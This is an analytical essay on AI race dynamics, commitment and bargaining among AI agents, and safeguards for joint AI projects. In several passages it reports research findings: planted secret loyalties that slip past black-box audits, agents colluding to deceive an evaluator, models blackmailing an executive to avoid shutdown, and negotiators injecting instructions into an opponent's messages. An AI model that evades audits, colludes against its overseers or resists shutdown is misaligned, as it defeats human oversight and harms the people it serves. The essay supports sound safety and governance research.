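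As safeguards, Davidson and colleagues propose that developers train models to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and that outsiders check the models for hidden loyalties. They also want several groups, such as different parts of government, to have access to the strongest models. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that auditors who could only prompt a model mostly missed a loyalty the researchers had planted, but that checking the training data revealed it. Partners in a joint project should therefore insist on seeing the training data as well as the finished model.

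Other safeguards are meant to stop one member from taking over the project. In MacAskill's draft, half the data centres are in the United States and half in other founding countries, and every founder has access to switches that can shut them down. Any partner could use the switches to defend itself, but also to paralyse the project. If each of nine founders had a 2% chance per year of using them by mistake or for political advantage, at least one would do so in about one year in six.

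The founders would also hold separate parts of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them. Cryptographers have known how to split a secret this way since 1979. But a computer has to unlock the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the building might then be able to copy them. Forethought proposes this safeguard only if it is technically feasible.

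Relying on a written promise instead has a discouraging precedent. In 1943 the United States and Britain agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb, and British scientists joined the Manhattan Project. Three years later Congress passed a law that banned sharing nuclear secrets with any country, and many of its members didn't know about the wartime agreement. Britain could do little except build its own bomb, which took until 1952. The partners in an AI project would at least have some leverage, since half of the data centres would be on their territory and American chipmakers would still need Dutch and Japanese equipment.

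## Rules for AI systems that bargain and make commitments

Partners in a joint project, parties to a treaty and companies in a pact would all still have disputes. They may leave many of these to AI systems, which can negotiate at any hour and reply in seconds. Agreements among people would then cover only part of the problem. Two AI systems could each follow their owner's instructions perfectly and still start a fight that neither owner wanted, because the owners' interests conflict and the systems bargain badly.

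*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of interacting AI systems into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two allied air-defence systems each leave the same missile to the other. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that all of them would have preferred. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, as when pricing agents jointly keep prices high. Seven conditions make these failures more likely: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable dynamics, trouble with commitment and trust, goals or abilities that emerge only in groups, and weak security.

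War can follow when a rising state cannot bind itself to its promises, so software that could bind its owner would remove one cause of war. But the same software could also make threats believable.

### Programs that read each other

An AI system might be able to prove what it will do in the future, which a human negotiator can't, because others could in principle inspect its code and its owner could lock that code. It could also examine a rival's secret, report one agreed fact and erase everything else it learned, which no human inspector can do.

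*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) showed what inspection could achieve. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two developers score −1 each if both test their models and −2 each if both rush. Each developer now submits a program that reads the other's program and then chooses whether to test or rush. If the other program is identical to itself, A's program chooses to test. Otherwise, it chooses to rush.

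| B submits | What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same program as A | Both test | −1 | −1 |
| A program that always rushes | Both rush | −2 | −2 |
| A program that always tests | Only A rushes | 0 | −3 |

B can do no better than copy A's program, and the same is true for A. This makes the pair a program equilibrium, and both developers test even though they play only once and nobody enforces anything. However, two programs that always rush are also in equilibrium, so openness allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it.

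Tennenholtz's program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy ends the cooperation, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. Rival companies would never write identical software anyway.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) replaces the comparison with a proof. Each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with each other, despite the apparent circularity, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs cooperate would make both cooperate, so the theorem guarantees that such a proof exists. Such a program never cooperates with one that defects,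 because a sound system can't prove something false.

Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, matched this cautious program against a trusting one, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other will defect. They proved that the trusting program cooperates and the cautious one defects. In the developers' game the trusting side would score −3, so a negotiator should check what each side's program has to prove before it cooperates or defects.

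These results are far from applying to real AI systems. Nobody can prove much about what a frontier model will do, and Hammond and colleagues found no practical applications of this kind of mutual transparency. Duclaux and colleagues also proved that transparency doesn't help if each side can change what its program does without changing what the other side observes. The stable outcomes are then the same as in the ordinary game, and both developers rush. In Clifton's example, two robots read each other's code before pressing a button, but a robot whose code returns "cooperate" might still press a different button.

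Transparency can also help AI systems cooperate when they shouldn't. In simulations by Duclaux and colleagues, programs cooperated more when they knew more about one another. But when a company uses one AI system to check another, the two may cooperate to hide a problem. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that in the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, some agents ended their own runs to get information for others as the group tried to trick its evaluator. So although two states might want their negotiating systems to be open to each other, a company should be wary of letting a model study its supervisor.

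### The race to commit first

In the game of Chicken, a driver wins by throwing the steering wheel out of the window before the other driver does. An AI system might be able to make the same kind of commitment just by altering its own code. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 post *The Commitment Races problem* argues that agents who care only about consequences will threaten anyone who might give in, and will give in to any threat they believe. Whoever commits first therefore gains a great deal, so each agent has a reason to commit before it has finished thinking.

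The disaster comes when both commit before learning what the other has done. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying but have different ideas of a fair demand. Suppose that A and B are dividing 100 units of computing power, that B can use at most 50, and that a fight leaves both with nothing. Two standard rules for a fair split disagree about this case:

- The Nash solution maximises the product of the two gains, which gives A 50 and B 50.
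- The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution divides in proportion to the most that each could hope for, here 100 and 50, which gives A about 67 and B about 33.

If A has committed to fight anyone who offers it less than 67, and B has committed to fight anyone who demands more than 50, they will fight, and each will think it is standing up to a bully.

The 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that a superintelligence would foresee the danger of commitment races. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two demands from becoming a disaster. Kokotajlo argues instead that a system would feel the pressure to commit early before it was wise enough to resist. That is plausible, though neither side has much evidence beyond argument.

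Whether mutual transparency helps depends on what the parties can see and when. Clifton notes that a country that monitors its rival closely may notice a doomsday device under construction while there is still time to object. But transparency can also encourage commitments, since a driver in a game of chicken has less reason to throw out the steering wheel if the other driver can't see it happen. Inspections that reveal only finished commitments are therefore the worst kind, because they reward whoever finishes first.

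A waiting period could make early inspection more useful. If commitments became binding only after 30 days on a shared register, A and B would discover that they had claimed 117 units between them and could withdraw. But a state that expected an attack next week would not wait, and the first party to register might still have an advantage.

Clifton also suggests that an agent could commit to fighting only if the other refuses a reasonable split, rather than whenever it doesn't get the whole prize. In the earlier game of Chicken, each player gets −0.1 on average in the mixed-strategy equilibrium, where both choose at random. Tossing a coin to decide who yields would give each player 0 on average, so both would be better off. But if each is confident that the other will back down, neither will accept the coin toss.

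### Extortion

Clifton's threat game shows why commitment makes extortion easier. A target that gives in loses 5, and the threatener gains 5. If the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the target loses 10 and the threatener loses 2. A threatener who is free to reconsider has no reason to accept that loss after a refusal, so the target can ignore the threat. But if the threatener has handed the decision to a program that can't be changed and will punish refusal, the target should give in, since losing 5 is better than losing 10.

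The target could lock in a refusal first, but then both sides are in a commitment race again. Promises can also help criminals. Hammond and colleagues point out that ransomware becomes more effective if the hacker can guarantee to restore the victim's files after payment.

AI systems may also make threats that nobody asked for. In Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers gave 16 models control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other options, and the models are now old, so the figure doesn't show how often current systems would do this in real workplaces.

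### Making a threat harmless

A surrogate goal is something an AI representative treats as important so that others will threaten that instead of what the AI's owner really values. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Caspar Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

Suppose a company's negotiating system treats a rival burning its own money as just as bad as the rival attacking the company. The rival can then threaten to burn its money instead of threatening to attack. With Clifton's numbers, the rival loses slightly less by carrying out this threat (1.9 instead of 2), and the company loses nothing. The last row assumes that the system gives in to either threat 60% of the time.

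| Outcome | Real threat: company, rival | Surrogate threat: company, rival |
|---|---|---|
| The system gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 |
| The system refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 |
| Average | −7, 2.2 | −3, 2.24 |

Both sides do better on average with the surrogate threat, and neither has to become more or less stubborn. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea into a general theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2022). A safe Pareto improvement is a change to a game that leaves no player worse off, however they would have played the original, so the players don't have to agree on who would have won.

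A surrogate goal works only if the rival believes that the system really cares about it, for example that the system really minds the rival burning its own money. If the system does care, the company may be tempted to protect that goal with another surrogate, and then another, and Clifton warns that it might give up more each time. Surrogate goals also don't help when the attacker wants the harm itself. A state that wants to stop a rival's superintelligence project will not burn its own money instead of attacking the project.

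*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can be given such a goal. It uses 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate one. In one scenario, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours unless a restaurant owner buys an advertisement. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A model with the right surrogate goal should give in equally often to both threats. To test this, the researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario.

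Explaining the idea in a prompt worked badly. Further training on examples and a procedure with three separate prompts both worked much better. In the procedure, the first prompt has a model detect a surrogate threat, the second has it rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and the third has it answer the rewritten version with no mention of the surrogate. The three-prompt method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 other scenarios, where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by roughly 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for further training.

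The models, which included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, were old and could only give in or refuse. No opponent had to decide whether to believe in the surrogate goal, so its credibility remains untested. A more basic problem was that, in early trials, even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones, until the researchers told them not to.

### Safer games of Chicken

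*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) applies the same logic to Chicken. In its example, B has an extra option that gives A 8 and B nothing. B would never choose this option without an agreement, but its total payoff of 8 is the highest in the game, and the next-best total is 6. The players agree to let a symbolic round of Chicken decide what they actually do, including whether B takes the extra option and how much A pays B in return. Each cell shows the payoffs before and after the agreement, with A's first.

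| | B dares | B swerves |
|---|---|---|
| A dares | −9, −9 → −2, −2 | 5, 1 → 5, 3 |
| A swerves | 1, 5 → 3, 5 | 3, 3 → 4, 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This keeps the incentives the same, so a player who would have dared before should still dare. Even two players who are each sure of winning can accept the agreement, though they could not accept the coin toss.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld ran 50,000 random games of each of several sizes and found that allowing such payments made safe improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But payments also made it harder to choose among the improvements, because the players could shift the gains from one to the other, so an agreement that avoids one bargaining problem may create a smaller one. All the players must also be able to make binding joint commitments, which rival states cannot do. In an earlier paper, *Promises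 Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld studied commitments that the parties can verify only afterwards, and found that in some cases even deciding whether a safe improvement exists is computationally hard.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) proposes that programs could also renegotiate when their demands clash. Suppose A and B, who claimed 67 and 50 units, had both included a clause that replaces a fight with an outcome better for both. Each might then take what the other's demand left over, which is 50 units for A and 33 for B. That is wasteful but much better than war. However, A now loses nothing by demanding 67 instead of 50. If the clause leads everyone to demand more, clashes will become more common.

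### Revealing a secret only when it is safe

In 1904, Japan could not use its private knowledge of its own strength to get a better deal from Russia, because a convincing explanation would have revealed its war plan and spoiled it. In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Revelation* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton proposed a way around this problem, in which programs would reveal private information only to other programs that had committed not to exploit it.

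Suppose two states, A and B, dispute $100, and a war would cost each of them $10. A has a cyberweapon that raises its chance of winning from 50% to 80%, so war is worth $70 to A. B doesn't know about the weapon. It thinks war is worth $40 to itself and offers A no more than $60, so A attacks. If A demonstrates the weapon, B repairs the weakness it exploits, and A's chance of winning returns to 50%.

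With conditional disclosure, B's system first commits to accept a split of $75 for A and $25 for B if A's evidence is genuine, and to tell B nothing else. A's system then provides the evidence. Both states do better than in a war, which would leave A with $70 and B with $10. But B can infer from the settlement that a weakness exists and may go looking for it, so A would want the money first.

### How current models bargain

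In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, then ran about 180,000 negotiations between the resulting agents. Warm agents did better on all the main measures, while dominant ones were especially good at claiming a larger share. Some agents used tricks that have no human equivalent, such as putting instructions for the opposing model in their messages. An AI treaty negotiator vulnerable to this could give away its owner's position without any bargaining.

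Models have done worse in games with higher imagined stakes. Hammond and colleagues summarise a 2024 test in which 15 language models shared fisheries, pastures and the right to pollute. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. In another 2024 experiment, five models each ran eight simulated countries, and all five showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. *AI Arms and Influence* reports newer nuclear simulations in which Claude often went further than it had signalled. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the 21 games.

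No lives were at stake in these games, and a model may act differently when it suspects a test. The results also depend on the instructions and options researchers provide. More importantly for commitment races, none of these experiments let the models lock their own code or inspect an opponent's. In *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, DiGiovanni (2026) plans tests closer to these conditions, to find models that endorse commitments that would rule out a safe improvement later. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026) reports that participants in a February workshop stressed the need for tests of unambiguously bad behaviour.

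### Which commitments should be allowed?

Human institutions already treat promises and threats differently. Courts enforce contracts, but as Clifton observes, the law doesn't usually let people commit to a threat by asking to be locked up if they fail to carry it out. Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if one state obtained it by an unlawful threat of force, and this should hold whether a diplomat or an AI system made the threat. Developers could apply the same distinction by building systems that can bind themselves to a settlement but not to an attack.

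The distinction fails for deterrence, which consists of threats that many people want to retain. A policy of never paying kidnappers is also a harsh but defensive commitment. A narrower rule would allow such commitments and forbid only those that nobody can call off. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", was designed to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. Once triggered, it would have left little chance to call off the attack.

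Keeping a person in charge makes a threat less credible, so a government may be tempted to remove them. Human control may also fail to prevent mistakes. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people aboard. The system's operators had one minute to override it and chose to trust it.

The US defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy does not cover cyberattacks, blockades or sanctions, where an automated threat could start a crisis.

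### Identity, liability and disputes

A promise from an AI agent is worth little if its owner can delete the agent and start another under a new name. Hammond and colleagues therefore support unique identifiers for agents, which would let others keep a record of how each one behaves. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports a related proposal to adapt tools used against human collusion, such as audits, sanctions and leniency for whistleblowers, to AI agents. These tools are harder to apply when agents can change identity or when it is unclear which agent caused a given harm.

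Tying each identifier to a company with assets would make both problems easier to solve. The company could also post a bond. If breaking a deal would earn the company $10 million and the victim could prove the breach half the time, the bond would have to exceed $20 million to deter it. Reputation can also encourage bad behaviour, because an agent can become known for carrying out its threats, but it would have to absorb the losses from doing so and escape punishment.

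Commercial law already covers some agreements made by AI systems. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every American state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. In 2024, the UN's trade law commission published a model law on automated contracting that countries can choose to adopt. That year, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for a false statement its website's chatbot made about refunds. Technical standards are appearing too. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, uses digitally signed mandates so that a seller can check what a user has authorised an agent to buy.

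AI agents, however, act much faster than courts. Financial markets handle a similar problem with automatic trading halts. In the American "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices plunged within minutes, and a five-second halt in one futures market helped them recover. Negotiating systems could similarly freeze all threats and deadlines when demands escalate too quickly, until people have reviewed them.

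Companies could accept such a rule in a contract and let an arbitrator decide what happens next. States have much less recourse, because the International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between them only if both have consented. If an American AI system and a Chinese one bound themselves to conflicting demands today, officials might try the incident channel that the two countries approved in September, but its published terms do not specify that a bargaining failure counts as an incident.

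## Is restraint in each side's own interest?

Nearly every arrangement described so far requires governments or companies to hold back. Whether they need penalties to do so, or only good evidence that the other side is holding back too, depends largely on how dangerous they think the race is.

### How danger changes the game

Two states, A and B, can each race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 0.5. If either races, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but both get −4 if there is a disaster. Without a disaster, a state that races alone always wins, and two racing states are equally likely to win. When danger is low, the chance of disaster is 5% if one state races and 10% if both do. When danger is high, the chances are 20% and 25%. The table gives A's payoffs.

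| | Low danger, B holds back | Low danger, B races | High danger, B holds back | High danger, B races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 | −0.8 |
| A races | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0 | −0.625 |

At low danger, a lone racer gets 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 4 = 0.75, which is more than the 0.5 from mutual restraint. Racing is also better against another racer. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and it would take a penalty of more than 0.25 to make restraint the better choice. At high danger, racing alone yields only 0, so neither state wants to break a mutual halt. But a state that expects its rival to race should still race, because −0.625 is better than −0.8. This is a Stag Hunt, in which assurance that the rival will hold back may be enough. The game changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a Stag Hunt when a lone racer's chance of causing a disaster passes 10%.

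When danger is high, holding back is A's better choice if it sees at least a 26% chance that B will hold back too. Fear of defeat raises this threshold. If losing the race were worth −2 to A instead of 0, A would have to be about 67% sure that B would hold back, although the game would still be a Stag Hunt.

Both states have to see the danger, though. If A believes the high figures and B believes the low ones, B will race whatever A does, and A will race because it expects B to. A might then achieve more by convincing B of the danger than by promising to hold back.

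*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* gives a more general rule. Let W be the value of winning and D the loss from a disaster, both compared with a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. Racing alone becomes worse than a mutual halt once the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + D). That threshold is 10% if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula doesn't include the harm from losing to a rival, which is the usual reason people give for racing.

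A commenter on the post objected that leaders also have personal stakes. A leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see a quick win as the difference between dying and living almost forever, which makes W very large. The post's author replied that this probably doesn't influence government officials yet, but might well influence the heads of AI companies.

### Skill, safety and the number of racers

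In these examples a state either races or doesn't, but in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) each team chooses how careful to be. A team has a fixed level of skill and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

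Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose a leader with a skill of 1.4 faces a rival with a skill of 1, they know each other's skill, and their enmity is 1. The rival has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, which gives it a score of 1. To stay ahead, the leader has to cut its safety to about 0.4, which gives it a 60% chance of causing a disaster when it wins. With a skill of 2, the leader could have kept all its precautions and still won.

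The next table applies their formulas to teams whose skill ranges from 0 to 2. An enmity of 0.2 matches the payoffs in the earlier example, where a state's payoff is 1 lower if it loses than if it wins, and 5 lower if there is a disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
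| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 12% | 10% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.2 | 0% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, lower enmity always reduces the risk, and enmity can fall because rivals trust each other more or just because they become more afraid of a disaster.

Adding teams usually makes things worse, which is an argument for merging projects. The exception is when each team knows only its own skill, because then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win when more teams are racing.

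Surprisingly, the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would win it. When everyone knows everyone's skill, a leader with a close rival has to cut its precautions even if both are highly skilled. Armstrong and colleagues call this an information hazard, meaning a danger that comes from knowing something true. They also suggest steering research towards kinds of AI where skipping precautions saves little time.

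### Does it help to know who is ahead?

This result assumes that the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck, so it may not be a general argument against rivals sharing information. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) adds luck to the model and finds that openness is more dangerous than secrecy only when small advantages largely decide who wins.

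If k is a state's skill minus its safety, the chance that state 1 beats state 2 is

e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> / (e<sup>mk<sub>1</sub></sup> + e<sup>mk<sub>2</sub></sup>).

(Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, not enmity.) The number m measures decisiveness. A state that is ahead by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. In one example with high enmity, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that open information becomes the more dangerous condition at about m = 6.

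Open information makes states compete less when it reveals a wide gap between them, because the leader is safe and the laggard has little hope of catching up. If it reveals that they are close, they may abandon their precautions to get ahead. When luck matters more to the outcome, cutting corners gives less of an advantage, so close rivals become more careful and the benefit of openness outweighs the harm.

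They illustrate this with the Cold War. In autumn 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", hoping the United States would think it was too far behind to compete. The Americans couldn't see the missiles. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was well ahead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 missiles to its own 40. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Also in autumn 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, which everyone could see. The gap was small, and the United States hurried its own satellite into orbit four months later.

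The examples make the mechanism more plausible but don't test it, because a model with two opposing effects can fit many outcomes after the fact. Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race becomes more decisive as the path to success becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could forecast the remaining work quite accurately, and secrecy and spending increased. AI companies that think they can see the route to self-improving AI may be in a similar position.

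This complicates the case for companies publishing their loss curves, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, because publishing them could make both sides hurry in a close and decisive race. Evidence that a rival has stopped a training run poses less of this risk, because it shows what the rival is doing but not necessarily how skilled it is.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find another source of danger when the losing state can also cause a disaster, for example in its own tests. Each state then gets only part of the benefit of its own caution, so it takes less care. This seems closer to the real AI race than the original assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company in second place can still lose control of its model.

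A leader may also be able to persuade its rival to hold back by offering benefits. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for other discoveries from the leader. Under some conditions the pact is self-enforcing, because each side gains more from keeping it than from leaving. It resembles the bargain in which states gave up nuclear weapons and received help with civilian reactors. But a leader in AI would have to find discoveries that are valuable enough to trade and don't help the laggard build the forbidden system.

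### Building carefully or not building at all

The models also differ in what they mean by restraint. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, assume that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, and that each chooses between a normal pace and an accelerated one. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Let x be the chance, below one half, that a country going at the normal pace beats one that accelerates. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma if

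(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before counting the danger. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, that gain is 2, so the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when c is less than 2. When c is more than 2, mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable.

In this model, unlike in the post's formula, the harm from losing matters, because somebody always builds AGI. One country wins and the other loses even if both are careful. People who disagree about whether fear of China makes a halt impossible may therefore be imagining different kinds of halt, one in which nobody builds AGI and one in which somebody still does.

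Abraham and colleagues also study a longer race, in which AGI may or may not arrive in each round and ordinary AI earns money in the meantime. With the numbers above and c set at 1, accelerating alone has a net advantage of 1 when AGI arrives. If each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI, restraint is stable as long as it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, restraint has to earn at least 1 more, so cooperation gets harder as AGI gets closer. Restraint may not earn more at all, because a company that hurries usually has better products to sell.

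Two countries can help sustain restraint by threatening that both will accelerate permanently after any breach. Under this threat, restraint can last if AGI is still far away and two careful countries earn more from ordinary AI than two hurried ones. Each country must also be able to detect a breach.

The model leaves out a lot, as its authors acknowledge. The two countries are identical and agree about the danger, companies make no choices of their own, and the danger is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Because of that last assumption, a country always accelerates once its rival has, since doing so adds no danger. Root later extended a different RAND model to include dangers that accumulate over time, and found that these dangers could create conditions for cooperation against the technology's spread.

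Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for a disaster so bad that a state would stop even if its rival didn't. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a disaster, while a state that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a disaster costs C. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about how to build superintelligence, their formulas give these results:

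| Cost of a disaster (C) | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does |

Doubling the technical uncertainty lowers the first threshold to about 0.8, since a state that isn't sure it can win has less reason to take the risk. When the race is uneven, the leader sometimes pauses while the laggard races. If the leader would win an equal race 88% of the time, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. These figures quantify the risk a leader takes by pausing under the lead-first strategy.

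The payoffs in the paper make the pause more attractive than the word "moratorium" suggests. The paper assumes that if both states pause, one of them still eventually wins, with a perfectly safe superintelligence. Nobody knows how to make superintelligence perfectly safe, and a pause that removed only some of the danger would be worth less. A permanent ban would have different payoffs from either kind of pause.

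The 15% figure is a judgement based on surveys of AI researchers, whose estimates vary widely. Roussel and colleagues also leave out domestic politics, and two of the seven are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. These points don't make the algebra wrong, but they do mean the paper shows only that a moratorium could be in a state's interest.

They argue that leaders increasingly see the danger, but most of their evidence is open letters, polls and new safety institutes from 2023 and 2024. The US government has since adopted a plan to win the AI race, so opinion can move in either direction.

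Dasdan ranks transformative AI above climate change and nuclear weapons on an index of how hard it is for the parties to coordinate. But the argument that AI development is a coordination tragedy holds only if racing is each actor's best choice whatever the others do, which is disputed.

### Is China trying to get there first?

Applying the formulas requires knowing each side's actual preferences, which are much harder to find. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They find neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying promoting this story comes from American technology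 companies, which benefit if Washington believes it.

Chinese companies' behavior supports this view to some extent. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, and that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models. A government that expected the best model to decide the balance of power would probably not let companies give theirs away. But the Chinese government might change its mind once the models were more powerful, and free models are also a good way to win users.

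Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing mainly to make AI cheaper to run, get more people to use it and build it into machines. It names the founder of DeepSeek and the chief executive of Alibaba as exceptions who talk openly about AGI. Four American companies alone had announced $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

That gap in spending has two possible explanations. Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, told a House of Representatives committee that China's approach reflects Beijing's priorities but also a shortage of computing power and capital. If China isn't racing because it lacks chips, it may start when it gets them, and it is trying hard to make its own.

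The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* disputes the idea that China cares only about practical uses of AI. It points out that the state builds computing centres and funds research, while expecting companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance to turn breakthroughs into products. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Roussel and colleagues note that Wu's plan came with more than $53 billion of investment. This is good evidence about Alibaba but weaker evidence about the Chinese leadership, since a chief executive also needs to impress investors.

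By November 2026 more Chinese companies were discussing AI that improves itself. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but has the impression that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously and not superintelligence. If that is right, these companies have less reason to race because they see less to gain from winning. But they also see less danger in going fast, and in the worked example low danger makes racing the better choice.

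All this evidence is public. A secret state project could exist, so American planners will probably hesitate to rely on it.

### What do American leaders want?

American leaders talk about a race much more openly. In 2024 the same congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who in August 2026 called for actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". They also quote President Trump, who declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

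The government's actions, including its chip sales to China, have been less consistent. The Wire China observed in 2025 that the administration seemed more sceptical about AGI than its race rhetoric implied, and put more emphasis on keeping American AI products dominant around the world. The two sides would still be competing for market share, but losing a sale is a much smaller defeat than permanent subordination, and neither side would start a war over it.

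Company leaders say they are worried about an AI catastrophe. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance at 10% or more, and that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has called it "definitely non-zero". By the post's formula, a 10% chance makes the race a Stag Hunt for anyone who thinks disaster is at least nine times as bad as winning is good.

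They are racing anyway, but this doesn't prove that they don't mean it, although some people think it does. Racing is a stable outcome in both the Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma, so we can't tell from it which game they think they are playing. We would learn more from their response to a credible offer of mutual restraint. They would accept it and let others check their compliance if they thought they were in a Stag Hunt, but would sign and look for ways to cheat if they thought they were in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

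### How beliefs changed in 2026

Warnings about losing control of AI reached higher levels of both governments during the autumn. In September, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that warnings from Anthropic's researchers had attracted attention in China, where policymakers were already preparing for some of the same risks. On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The post by jacquesthibs cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who considered this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. But the *Qiushi* article did not call for slowing AI development, and it may express only the journal's own view.

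Four days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" on AI. In mid-September he had been insisting that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. In a Pew survey that February, 63% of Americans had said AI was advancing too quickly and 2% had said too slowly.

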